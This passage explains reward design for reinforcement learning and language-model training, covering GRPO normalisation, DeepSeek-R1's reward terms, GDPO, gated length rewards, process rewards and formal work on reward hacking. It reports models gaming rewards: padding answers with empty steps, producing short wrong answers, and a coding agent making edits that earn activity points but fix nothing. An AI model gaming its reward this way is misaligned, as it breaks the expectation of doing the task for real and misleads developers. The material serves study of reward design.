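Adding the same amount to every reward in a group does not change the advantages. Potential-based shaping with a final potential of 0 would therefore do nothing here, because it lowers every answer's total by the same amount. In practice, developers add terms that change which answer is best, usually intentionally.

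### The usual terms

| Term | What it measures | Why developers add it |
|---|---|---|
| Checked correctness | Whether the answer matches a known solution, or the code passes its tests | It defines the task |
| Format | Whether the reasoning and answer are in the required places | A program can find the answer, and people can find the reasoning |
| Length | Whether the answer stays within a limit | Shorter answers need less computation |
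| Language consistency | The share of words in the intended language | The reasoning is easier to read |
| Preference score | A learned estimate of which answer a judge would prefer | Many tasks have no checkable solution |
| Drift penalty | How far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model | It limits how far training can change the model |

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, documents all of these except length. The company first trained a model called R1-Zero on correctness and format alone, weighted equally. A program compared final answers in mathematics with known solutions and ran tests on code. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

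R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the main model, R1, DeepSeek therefore added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language. This reward slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept it to make the reasoning easier to read.

R1 also had to handle requests without checkable answers. DeepSeek trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, using an earlier language model to judge which answer in each pair was more helpful. It trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, while the safety model scored the whole response.

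For the drift penalty, DeepSeek used the formula

ρ − log ρ − 1

where ρ is the probability of an answer under the reference model divided by its probability under the current model. The penalty is zero if the two probabilities are equal, 0.19 if training has doubled the probability and 0.31 if it has halved it. DeepSeek multiplied it by 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty limited the speed of drift more than the total. GRPO applies this penalty outside the advantage, so normalisation doesn't change its weight.

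The peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), reports scores for each stage. The last stage, which introduced the preference scores, raised R1's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 62.1% to 87.6%. AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. The preference scores probably explain much of the AlpacaEval gain, but the last stage also used new kinds of prompts. The finished model could still mix languages when a question was in neither English nor Chinese.

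### When a weight of 0.2 has full strength

Suppose a model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0.2 for good formatting. It writes four answers to a hard question. All four are wrong, but two are well formatted, so the rewards are 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.1, so normalizing the rewards gives the well-formatted answers an advantage of +1 and the other two −1.

On an easier question, all four answers are well formatted and two are correct. The rewards are 1.2, 1.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the advantages are again +1 and −1. The model therefore learns formatting from the hard question as strongly as it learns correctness from the easier one, and this would still be true if the format weight were reduced to 0.002.

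The weight does matter when both terms vary within a group. If one answer is correct but untidy, another is wrong but tidy, and two are wrong and untidy, their advantages are 1.70, −0.24, −0.73 and −0.73. The weight determines how much format counts relative to correctness within that group, but it doesn't make a question whose answers differ only in format count for less than one whose answers differ in correctness.

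If correctness and format each earn 1, a correct but badly formatted answer gets the same total reward as a wrong but well-formatted one. R1-Zero's equal weights allow such ties, but the problem was probably temporary because format is easy to learn. Once every answer in a group is well formatted, they all receive the same format reward, and subtracting the group average cancels it.

An obvious fix for the inflated format weight is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. The advantages would then be ±0.1 on the hard question and ±0.5 on the easier one. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek made this change in its later model DeepSeek-V3.2, which combines rewards for outcomes and language consistency with a length penalty.

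The change worked poorly when Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA used it to train a small model to call software tools. On a separate test, none of the model's outputs had the correct format, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO. Correctness scores in this task ranged from −3 to 3, while the format reward was 0 or 1. Because the change stopped amplifying the format reward in groups where correctness scores tied, differences in correctness may have outweighed it.

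### Normalising each term separately

Liu and colleagues propose *group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization* (GDPO). It calculates a separate group-normalised advantage for each term, then adds them with the designer's weights:

w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ

Finally, it normalises these sums across the whole batch of questions, so that adding more terms doesn't make the updates larger.

On the hard question with four wrong answers, the correctness advantages are zero and the format advantages are ±1, which a weight of 0.2 reduces to ±0.2. The batch step rescales all questions together, so these stay small compared with the advantages from questions where correctness varies. If correctness tied on every question in the batch, the rescaling would return the format advantages to full size.

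GDPO can also break ties between terms with equal weights. In the following group, one answer is correct but untidy, two are wrong but tidy, and one is wrong and untidy.

| Answer | GRPO advantage | GDPO sum before the batch step |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, badly formatted | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Wrong, well formatted (two answers) | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Wrong, badly formatted | −1.73 | −1.58 |

The correct answer ranks first only because correctness is rarer than good formatting in this group. If two answers were correct but untidy, one wrong but tidy, and one neither, the wrong but tidy answer would get 0.73 and the correct ones 0.42. Normalisation gives a yes-or-no term the least influence when half the answers pass and more when nearly all or nearly none do. A designer who cares most about correctness still has to give it a larger weight.

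Some ties also remain. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers, two of which pass only the first check while the third passes only the second. They write that GDPO would give these answers non-zero advantages, but with equal weights their formula gives zero for all three, because the advantages from the two checks are opposites and cancel.

In the tool-calling experiments, GDPO did somewhat better than GRPO. Over five training runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correctly formatted outputs with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. The gains for a 3-billion-parameter model were smaller, at 1.7 percentage points for accuracy and 0.6 for format.

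Other researchers soon adopted GDPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a model that searches for information, and *APE* (2026) uses it to train a model that rewrites prompts for image generators. However, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a handbook based on runs with one or a few GPUs, lists GDPO among the ideas that failed. Whether GDPO works well may depend on the task and the reward terms as well as on the formula.

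### Rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct

Liu and colleagues also trained models to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. An answer earned 1 for being correct and 1 for staying within the limit, so a short wrong answer earned as much as a correct one that was too long. The short wrong answer is much easier to produce. With both algorithms, the smallest model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness reward fell.

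Reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. On AIME, these reductions changed the share of answers over the limit by at most 1.3 percentage points, and the share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the length reward being easier to earn than the reward for correct answers. The model can earn the length reward on any question, including those it can't solve.

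They then restricted the length reward to correct answers. A short correct answer now earned 2, a long correct answer 1 and any wrong answer 0. The table shows AIME results for a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on R1's outputs.

| Training | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, any short answer rewarded | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, any short answer rewarded | 53.1% | 0.2% |
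| GRPO, only short correct answers rewarded | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, only short correct answers rewarded | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Without the gate, training with either algorithm made the model less accurate. The loss was smaller with GDPO than with GRPO, and only GDPO with the gate improved on the original model. Accuracy also fell in the two other models that Liu and colleagues trained without the gate. In the smallest model, AIME accuracy fell from 29.8% to 23.1% with GRPO and to 29.4% with GDPO. On easier mathematics tests, the two algorithms were often within a percentage point of each other, and GRPO was sometimes ahead.

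For this task, changing the gate affected accuracy about as much as changing the algorithm, and the two changes worked best together. The gate also made the effect of the weights more predictable. As Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on the gated length reward from 1 to 0.25, the share of long answers rose steadily.

### Capping the preference score

A learned preference score needs a different kind of correction, because the score itself becomes unreliable when the model pushes it very high. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compare the score r of an answer with the score r_ref of a reference answer to the same prompt, and use

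reward = sigmoid(r − r_ref)

The reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a judge would prefer the new answer to the reference answer. An answer that scores the same as the reference receives 0.5, one that scores 2 points higher receives 0.88, and one that scores 5 points higher receives 0.993. Raising the lead from 5 points to 10 adds less than 0.01 to the reward.

The sigmoid doesn't change how the reward model ranks the answers to a prompt, so an answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model still ranks first. But the language model gets little extra reward for finding it. The drift penalty stays the same size, so the added reward for an extreme score may no longer outweigh the penalty for moving further from the reference model.

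Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO and several versions of the reward. A second language model then compared the trained models' answers with those Gemma2-2B gave before reinforcement learning. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval after one pass through the training data.

| Treatment of the score | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0.0% |
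| Rescaled between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the lead over the reference | 70.8% |

Clipping may have failed because its limits follow the running average, so they rise as the model finds ways to raise its score. Increasing the drift penalty also helped. When Fu and colleagues raised its weight from 0.01 to 0.1, the preference score fell but the win rate rose.

The contrast between 0.1% and 70.8% overstates what a careful developer would gain. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid has only a limited effect on the best version of the model saved during training. It mainly keeps the model good for longer, so the developer doesn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment. One of the four models they tested, Qwen3-4B, did not collapse even without the sigmoid.

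The sigmoid also made less difference under GRPO. Fu and colleagues think this is because GRPO has no value network, which extreme rewards could destabilise. GRPO's normalisation also limits the effect of extreme rewards. In a group of five answers, no advantage can exceed 2, however high the score.

### Penalising known tricks

Developers can also add a penalty for each form of reward hacking they have seen. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Bin Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) did this for multiple-choice medical questions. The model was supposed to reason inside one pair of tags and answer inside another, but it sometimes reasoned outside the tags or gave the answer without reasoning. When asked how to treat a man's itchy, watery eyes, for example, it wrote only that ketotifen eye drops were the most appropriate treatment.

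Their training reward is

w_b × correctness − w_a × revealed answer − w_s × misplaced text

A program detects revealed answers by measuring how closely the reasoning resembles a list of phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the program uses the similarity score as the penalty. It also subtracts a fixed amount from the reward if the model writes too many words before the reasoning begins.

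Bin Tarek and Beheshti report better-formatted reasoning, less reward hacking and good accuracy compared with their baselines. But the penalties detect wording and position, not whether the reasoning supports the answer. Sound reasoning may well end with "we can conclude the answer is", which is one of the penalized phrases. The program compares these phrases with the whole block of reasoning, so a model might also avoid the penalty by surrounding a phrase with filler. Their definition of the correctness term also omits correct answers in the wrong format, which a model can produce by reasoning outside the tags.

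### More terms, more ways to score

Each added reward term is another quantity the model may raise without improving what the term was meant to measure. For example, when the target language is English, R1's language reward gives 0.9 to an answer with 90 English words and 10 Chinese ones. Adding 100 English words of padding raises the score to 0.95, although all the Chinese words remain. DeepSeek does not report that R1 padded its answers this way.

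Models have exploited length and style. Fu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues, which found that longer answers could account for much of the apparent improvement from training on human preferences. In Fu and colleagues' own experiment, the model trained on the unchanged preference score wrote answers more than twice as long as before and lost almost every comparison.

ODIN, a method designed to solve this problem, trains a reward model with separate outputs for length and quality, then uses only the quality score. In the test by Fu and colleagues, the language model trained on that score wrote the longest answers of any model, about four times as long as before training, and won no comparisons. Separating length from quality in the reward model's training data evidently didn't keep them separate once the language model began to optimise the score.

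DeepSeek took precautions against the same problem. It trained the helpfulness model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers with similar lengths. It used preference scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. For reasoning tasks, it used no learned reward models.

A rule-based term can also make a model worse at its main task. In a programming experiment, Liu and colleagues added a reward for code that runs without errors, which even a program that does nothing could earn. With GDPO, this reduced the share of faulty programs on one benchmark from 13.2% to 2.5%, but the share of tests passed fell on all four benchmarks, by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points. With GRPO, the share of tests passed rose on three of the four, so the extra term doesn't always reduce correctness.

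A reward with fewer terms isn't necessarily safer. R1-Zero's reward had no term for language, and the model mixed languages. Verma describes a search agent whose plain sum of several rewards encouraged reward hacking, and recommends giving the other rewards only when the answer is correct. But Verma also reports that training on answer accuracy alone collapsed, while training on a reward with several terms did not, and that without rewards for its behaviour the agent made too many calls to its search tool.

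## Mixing immediate and delayed rewards

Composite rewards often combine a reward the agent can earn on every step with one it earns only at the end. Their relative value depends on the discount factor and the length of the task as well as on the weights. Suppose a robot can stay at a safe spot, where it earns a bonus of 0.1 per step, or leave for a goal that is worth 100 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, staying forever is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10. A goal k steps away is worth 100 × 0.99ᵏ. When k exceeds about 229, this is less than 10, and the robot's best policy is to stay where it is.

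In general, if the bonus is b per step and the goal is worth R, the robot should leave for the goal when

γᵏR > b / (1 − γ), or equivalently k < ln( R(1 − γ) / b ) / ln(1/γ)

Raising γ helps only up to a point, because it also makes the bonus worth more.

| γ | Value of staying forever | Furthest goal worth leaving for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 43 steps |
| 0.99 | 10 | 229 steps |
| 0.997 | 33 | 365 steps |
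| 0.999 | 100 | None |

No discount factor makes a journey of more than about 367 steps worthwhile. Cutting the bonus to 0.01 would make journeys of up to 458 steps worthwhile at γ = 0.99, but a smaller bonus gives the robot less guidance.

### Fading out the immediate reward

The designer can instead multiply the bonus by a weight w that falls from 1 to 0 during training. Bahrpeyma calls this schedule-based shaping. Once w reaches 0, the training reward equals the base reward, so the best policy is the intended one, even if the bonus was misleading. If the bonus is potential-based and w stays fixed within each episode, the best policy is the same throughout training, because a potential multiplied by a constant is still a potential.

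Fading the bonus doesn't guarantee that the agent will find the best policy before training ends. Suppose the goal is 300 steps away and γ = 0.99. The goal is worth 4.9 and staying is worth 10w, so staying is the best policy until w falls below 0.49. If w falls evenly from 1 to 0 over 1,000 episodes, the robot has about 510 episodes to learn to stay put. It then has to discover a distant goal it may never have visited, with less than half the original bonus.

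Fading out a bonus that the agent still needs can also hurt, as happened with PIES in Montezuma's Revenge. Bahrpeyma says it is unresolved how the speed of such changes relates to the stability of learning.

### Giving each reward its own discount factor

A third option is to estimate the value of each reward separately. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) uses a network with two value outputs, one for the game's score and one for the novelty bonus. The agent adds the two estimates, which is valid because returns add up in the same way as rewards. Each output can have its own discount factor.

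In the safe spot example, if the bonus is discounted at 0.99 and the goal at 0.999, the robot should leave the spot when the goal is at most about 2,300 steps away. With 0.99 for both, the limit is 229 steps, and with 0.999 for both, the robot should never leave.

The two values can also treat the end of an episode differently. Burda and colleagues let the novelty return continue past "game over", because the agent can still find new places in its next game. If "game over" ended the novelty return, the agent might avoid a risky jump towards a secret room. The score return has to stop at "game over", or the agent could collect a reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

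In Montezuma's Revenge, letting the novelty return continue past "game over" helped the agent find more rooms, but the average score was about the same. Raising the discount factor for the game's rewards improved performance, while raising it for novelty hurt exploration. However, agents trained on novelty alone explored more rooms with a factor of 0.999 than with 0.99, so the best discount factor for one reward can depend on the other reward. The separate outputs were useful mainly because they allowed these different settings. When both returns stopped at "game over" and had the same discount factor, a single output did slightly better.

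Separate value estimates show how much each reward contributes to a choice, but the combined rewards can still favor a different policy from the base reward alone. With different discount factors, the agent's preferences can also reverse as it approaches a choice. Suppose the agent is ten steps from a fork where one branch gives a base reward of 10, with a discount factor of 0.99, and the other gives a novelty bonus of 15, with a discount factor of 0.9. At that distance, the rewards are worth 9.0 and 5.2, so the agent prefers the base reward. At the fork they are worth 10 and 15, so it takes the bonus.

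### Moving the final reward to the steps that caused it

RUDDER, short for "return decomposition for delayed rewards", replaces a final reward with rewards on the steps that made it more or less likely. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) trained an LSTM, a neural network with a memory, to predict after each step what the episode's total return will be. Each step's new reward is the resulting change in the prediction.

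Suppose a robot earns a reward of 10 for opening a door that requires a key. After the robot's first step, the network predicts a return of 2. The prediction rises to 9 when the robot picks up the key, and remains at 9 until the door opens. The first step earns 2, picking up the key earns 7, and every other step before the door opens earns nothing. The actual return is 10, so RUDDER adds a correction of 1 at the end. If the robot had lost the key for good, the prediction would have fallen from 9 to 0, and that step would have earned −9.

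Redistribution does not change the total reward of any episode, so every policy keeps the same expected return and the set of optimal policies stays the same. Because of the final correction, this holds even when the predictions are poor. It requires γ = 1, because with discounting, moving a reward earlier would give it more weight in the return, by different amounts for different policies.

*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) describes a small re-implementation in which the step rewards add up to the network's prediction of the episode's return, which only approximates the real return. Unless something corrects the difference, the guarantee also becomes approximate.

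With perfect predictions, each step's expected reward is the change in Q since the previous step, and the expected sum of later rewards is zero. The agent can then evaluate an action by averaging its immediate rewards. Arjona-Medina and colleagues contrast this with potential-based shaping, which leaves the delayed reward in place and can still be exponentially slow. A potential equal to the optimal values would also remove the delay, but designers rarely have one.

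If the last state contains all the information needed to predict the return, the network can predict it from that state alone without learning which earlier steps mattered. No reward then moves to those steps. RUDDER therefore uses the changes between consecutive steps as the network's input. Arjona-Medina and colleagues chose an LSTM because its prediction tends to change only when it stores new information. A network without memory predicts the return separately from each state, so its errors can produce rewards for steps that had no effect.

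Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on a task that sets an immediate reward against a delayed one. If the agent moves up and then right, it loses 50 at once but gains 150 after 20 moves. Any other opening earns 50 at once and nothing later. RUDDER learned the better opening exponentially faster than the other methods, including three kinds of potential-based shaping. But they designed this task to show the weakness of shaping, and the gains on ordinary games were smaller. Across 52 Atari games, RUDDER finished with a higher score than the standard algorithm in 29 and a lower one in 23. It did considerably better on four games they selected because the rewards were delayed. They warn that RUDDER may not help when rewards aren't delayed, and that its LSTM struggles with very long episodes.

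### When every extra step earns points

Language models that solve problems in many steps also receive delayed rewards. An *outcome reward* scores the finished answer, and a *process reward* scores an intermediate step. Step scores usually come from a *process reward model*, a network trained on examples of good and bad steps. According to Yang and colleagues, developers first paid people to label each step. Later methods complete an unfinished answer many times and count how often the result is correct, which is cheaper but often gives worse labels.

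In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) added the scores for all the steps to a reward for a correct answer. Because the scores were positive, the model could earn more by writing more steps. In one example, five sensible steps towards the tenth term of a sequence scored between 0.93 and 0.98. The model then added steps such as "ready", "nothing" and an emoji, which scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The total for the response was 146.42. With equal weights, nine pointless steps at 0.12 each would earn more than the 1 for a correct answer.

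This is the safe-spot problem without discounting, since the model keeps earning reward as long as it continues its answer. The model was less accurate than one trained on correctness alone. Adding a learned outcome score did not help either, probably because the program could already check the answer.

Gao and colleagues tried two fixes. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to zero. With a threshold of 0.9, the sensible steps get a reward of zero and "ready" gets −0.78. *Delta* uses the difference between neighbouring scores, so the intermediate scores cancel in the sum and extra steps can't raise the total without limit. Both fixes made training more stable for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Because Clip's rewards are all zero or negative, the model might raise its total by writing fewer steps, including fewer useful ones.

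### Rewarding a rise in the chance of success

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reward a step for how much it raises the chance of a correct answer. They measure this chance with a *prover*, a second policy that tries to finish the answer from each point. If Φ is the prover's chance of success, the reward for a step is

Φ(answer with the new step) − Φ(answer so far)

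This is potential-based shaping with γ = 1. Suppose the potential Φ is 0.2 for the question alone, 0.5 after a useful step, still 0.5 after a sentence that restates the question, and 1 after the correct final step. The rewards are 0.3, 0 and 0.5, which add up to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the final answer were wrong and Φ ended at 0, the total would be −0.2, however many steps there were. Padding adds no reward, and the sum of the step rewards duplicates the outcome reward, minus a constant.

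That cancellation would also remove most of the benefit. If training credited a step with all the progress that followed, the step's average credit would be a scaled-up version of its credit from the outcome reward. Setlur and colleagues therefore credit each step with the model's own chance of success after it, plus a weight α times that step's progress alone.

The standard guarantee does not cover this version. Suppose one step raises the prover's chance of finishing correctly by 0.4 but leaves the model with a 10% chance. Another raises the prover's chance by only 0.1 but leaves the model with a 30% chance. With α = 1, the first step gets 0.5 and the second 0.4, although the current model is more likely to finish correctly after the second. Setlur and colleagues' analysis therefore requires that changes in the prover's chance not conflict too much with the model's own prospects.

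If the model is its own prover, the update is equivalent to training on outcomes alone. A very weak prover almost always fails and a very strong one almost always succeeds, so neither can be used to tell which steps helped. For example, suppose the prover gives the model four attempts and succeeds if any of them does. A step that raises the model's chance of success per attempt from 10% to 20% then raises the prover's chance from 34% to 59%. With 32 attempts, the prover's chance rises only from 97% to nearly 100%.

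Setlur and colleagues trained models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Adding step rewards made both more than 7% more accurate than training with outcome rewards alone, and they reached the same accuracy in roughly a fifth to a sixth of the training. This comparison doesn't count the many completions needed to train the step scorer. The smaller model was the better prover for both. After training, the models also solved many problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts, which suggests that step rewards helped them find new solutions.

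### DeepSeek's objections and later results

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts. It had trouble defining a step in general reasoning and telling whether a step was correct. Automatic labels weren't good enough, and human labelling would not scale. DeepSeek also expected the model being trained to exploit any learned reward model, and retraining the reward model would take more computation and complicate training. Process reward models could rank finished answers or guide a search, but in large-scale training their benefits didn't justify the extra computation.

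Steps can be difficult to define. *ExpRL* (2026), for example, uses a heading marker as the boundary between steps, because the original model already wrote several in each answer. After training with process rewards and a length limit, many answers contained one marker or none. A process reward with only one step to score differs little from an outcome reward. The paper attributes the change to the length limit, because a run without it kept a much wider range of step counts. But that run also used a different version of the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

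*Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) measures the average accuracy of answers completed from each step and rewards the change from one step to the next, rather than judging whether a step looks correct. The change was zero at most steps because a correct conclusion often needs several steps together. The method therefore finds the next large change and gives the steps before it a reduced share. According to the paper, this speeds up the learning of efficient reasoning.

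Sharing credit this way removes the cancellation that keeps padding from increasing the total reward. Suppose accuracy stays at 0.2 for two steps and then rises to 0.8, and each earlier step gets half as much credit as the one after it. The three steps receive 0.15, 0.3 and 0.6, which total 1.05 even though accuracy rose by only 0.6. A model could therefore get more reward by adding empty steps just before a step that raises accuracy.

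*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports the broadest negative result. The researchers split answers into steps using sentences, line breaks and explicit tags. They scored the steps with a language-model judge, with rules that checked intermediate values, and with measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these methods gave a useful signal on either of two datasets, for any of three model sizes. Plausible rewards for linear algebra and logical inference also differed greatly, which defeated the aim of a general method.

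Process rewards have worked in some settings, but not reliably enough to replace outcome rewards. Setlur and colleagues worked on problems with checkable answers and could generate many completions to estimate progress. The evidence is much less encouraging when developers have to guess what a good step looks like.

### Rewards for each turn of an agent

A language-model agent works in turns, each consisting of an action, such as a web search or a command, and its result. *Turn-level rewards* score these turns, which are easier to tell apart than steps of reasoning. A turn's effects can also be easier to verify. For instance, a program can check whether a web form contains the right address without judging the reasoning behind it.

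Verma warns that rewarding such actions separately can teach an agent to fill in fields repeatedly without submitting the form. The search agent trained on a plain sum of rewards had a similar problem. Its training reward stayed at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

The remedy there was to give the extra rewards only for correct answers. But if an agent almost never succeeds, that also removes the feedback that was supposed to help. Verma therefore recommends dividing the rewards into three groups:

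- Rewards and penalties for valid commands, safety and avoiding loops always apply.
- Rewards for progress apply only when a program confirms a real change, such as a correct value in a field.
- Rewards for efficiency apply only after confirmed progress or success.

This is sensible advice, but the second group still needs care. If the agent can clear a correct field and refill it for another reward, it can loop as the soccer robot did. A potential based on the number of correct fields would subtract the reward when the agent clears one.

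### A coding model that looked busy

Verma also tried to train a 14-billion-parameter model to repair real bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of software problems from GitHub. The model could edit files and run commands in a sealed environment. At first it received a reward only if the repaired program passed its tests. Within about 30 training steps, its outputs had shrunk to around four tokens.

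Almost every attempt had failed, so most groups had only zero rewards and gave GRPO almost nothing to learn from. Verma first added safeguards to keep the model's outputs from losing variety, and later gave points for the length of the work, running commands, producing output and changing code.

With the points, attempts in the same group no longer received identical scores, and Verma saw the first stable reward signal. That version also changed how the algorithm averaged its updates across tokens, so the points may not be the only reason for the stability. A larger run collapsed again, but after further changes, including a lower learning rate, the last run remained stable to step 146.

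According to Verma, the model responded by making more edits, running more tests and producing more code changes, none of which repaired the bugs. At the end of training, only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the highest rewards still came from the same problems as before. The average reward was 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at step 146. It should have risen if the model had kept earning more points for activity, so the extra activity probably began early or grew little afterwards.

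The bugs stayed unfixed partly because a useless edit earned the same points as a useful one. Rewarding newly passed tests would have matched the goal more closely, but so few attempts passed any that most groups would still have had identical scores. Verma also blames the model's limited ability, the small set of about 280 problems, and a final score that couldn't show which of roughly ten turns had mattered. All the runs used the same model, so they can't show how much better a more capable model would have done under the same scoring.

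Verma proposes instead that a stronger model supply a target for every token of the smaller model's own attempts. The smaller model can then learn from failed attempts, provided the stronger model can solve the problem. In a trial on school mathematics, accuracy rose by about one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. Verma presents the trial as a check that the method runs correctly and does not claim that the method solved the coding problem.

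## How designers misjudge shaped rewards, and how to test them

Verma's points for activity rewarded work that repaired nothing, and designers make similar mistakes in much simpler tasks.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines when such a mistake is possible. It compares a *true reward*, which expresses what the designer wants, with a *proxy*, which the agent trains on. In shaping, these are the base reward and the training reward. The pair is *hackable* if the agent could raise its expected return under the proxy and lower it under the true reward by switching from one policy to another.

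### Three policies and a biased coin

Suppose a cleaning robot has three policies.

| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean thoroughly | 10 | 10 |
| Clean quickly | 6 | 9 |
| Stay docked | 0 | 0 |

Both rewards rank the policies in the same order, so the pair is unhackable if these are the only options. If quick cleaning had a proxy return of 11, the robot could raise its proxy return by switching from thorough to quick cleaning, and the pair would be hackable.

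Now suppose the robot can choose at random before each run, cleaning thoroughly with probability 0.8 and staying docked with probability 0.2. This policy has an average return of 8 under both rewards. Switching from it to quick cleaning raises the proxy return from 8 to 9 but lowers the true return from 8 to 6, so the original pair of rewards is hackable once randomised policies are allowed. Hacking is ruled out for every choice of probabilities only if the proxy return for quick cleaning is exactly 6.

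Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this for any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that the agent can adjust its action probabilities slightly in any direction and stay within the set. On such a set, an unhackable proxy either gives every policy the same return or ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does. Potential-based shaping preserves the true reward's ranking when its guarantee holds.

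The theorem still applies if the agent is restricted to good policies, meaning all those whose return is within a fixed margin of the best. It also applies to the set of policies that almost always take the same action in each state.

If the set of policies is finite, however, and contains at least two that differ in how often they take some action in some state, then every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. The deterministic policies in a task with finitely many states and actions form a finite set. But the designer still has to work out which proxies are unhackable. Suppose an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen are each worth 1 when clean. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives 1 for cleaning just the attic, which is worth 1, and 0 for cleaning the other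 two rooms, which is worth 2.

The definition is strict because it counts any reversal, however small, and includes policies the agent would never find. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, even if doing so would earn a low proxy return and a high true one. Training on a hackable proxy can therefore still give a good policy, but they recommend validating the policy before deploying it.

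### Thirty experts and a small grid

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 experienced practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. They then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward and train an agent with it. All but one were students, mostly doctoral students.

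The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. On each step, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants chose the learning algorithm, its settings, and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

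For 53% of participants, the final reward had the wrong best policy in at least some layouts. Most rewards (83%) worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% also worked when they were in opposite corners. One participant chose these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Fed | −0.35 | 1 |

The agent's best policy was to stay at the water and keep drinking, even though the rewards seem to rank the situations sensibly. At the water, it could keep earning 0.3 while hungry. If it left to find food, it might become thirsty on the way and lose 1 per step until it got back.

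Most participants (83%) chose rewards by judging how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. Nearly all participants (97%) added shaping rewards, although every available algorithm could learn the task from just a reward for being fed.

Participants also fitted their rewards to particular algorithms. Booth and colleagues examined the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. Of these, 15 had rejected a reward that did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. With the DDQN algorithm, one rejected reward led to 138,092 fed steps over 5,000 training episodes, while the submitted reward led to 1,031. But the threshold for "better" was 20,000 fed steps, or only four per episode. Some of the 15 cases may also reflect chance, because there were three algorithms and often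 several rejected rewards to compare.

In a larger computer experiment that didn't rely on individual participants, Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards with discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5. They ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed. The rank correlations between discount factors were only 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship. They also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that participants had written, and the rank correlations between algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

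A reward that works well in one project may therefore fail in another that uses a different algorithm or discount factor. If researchers tune a reward for their own algorithm and then test a rival on it, the comparison is also unfair to the rival. These results all come from one small task, so the effect may be weaker or stronger elsewhere.

### Driving rewards that favour a crash

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) found similar problems in published work. It reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving. At least 13 used shaping rewards, for instance for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking other cars or not changing lanes. Of the ten papers it examined closely, eight used shaping, and none of those eight explicitly separated the shaping reward from the base reward.

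Nine of the ten rewards could be used to compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of those nine gave the crashing car a higher return.

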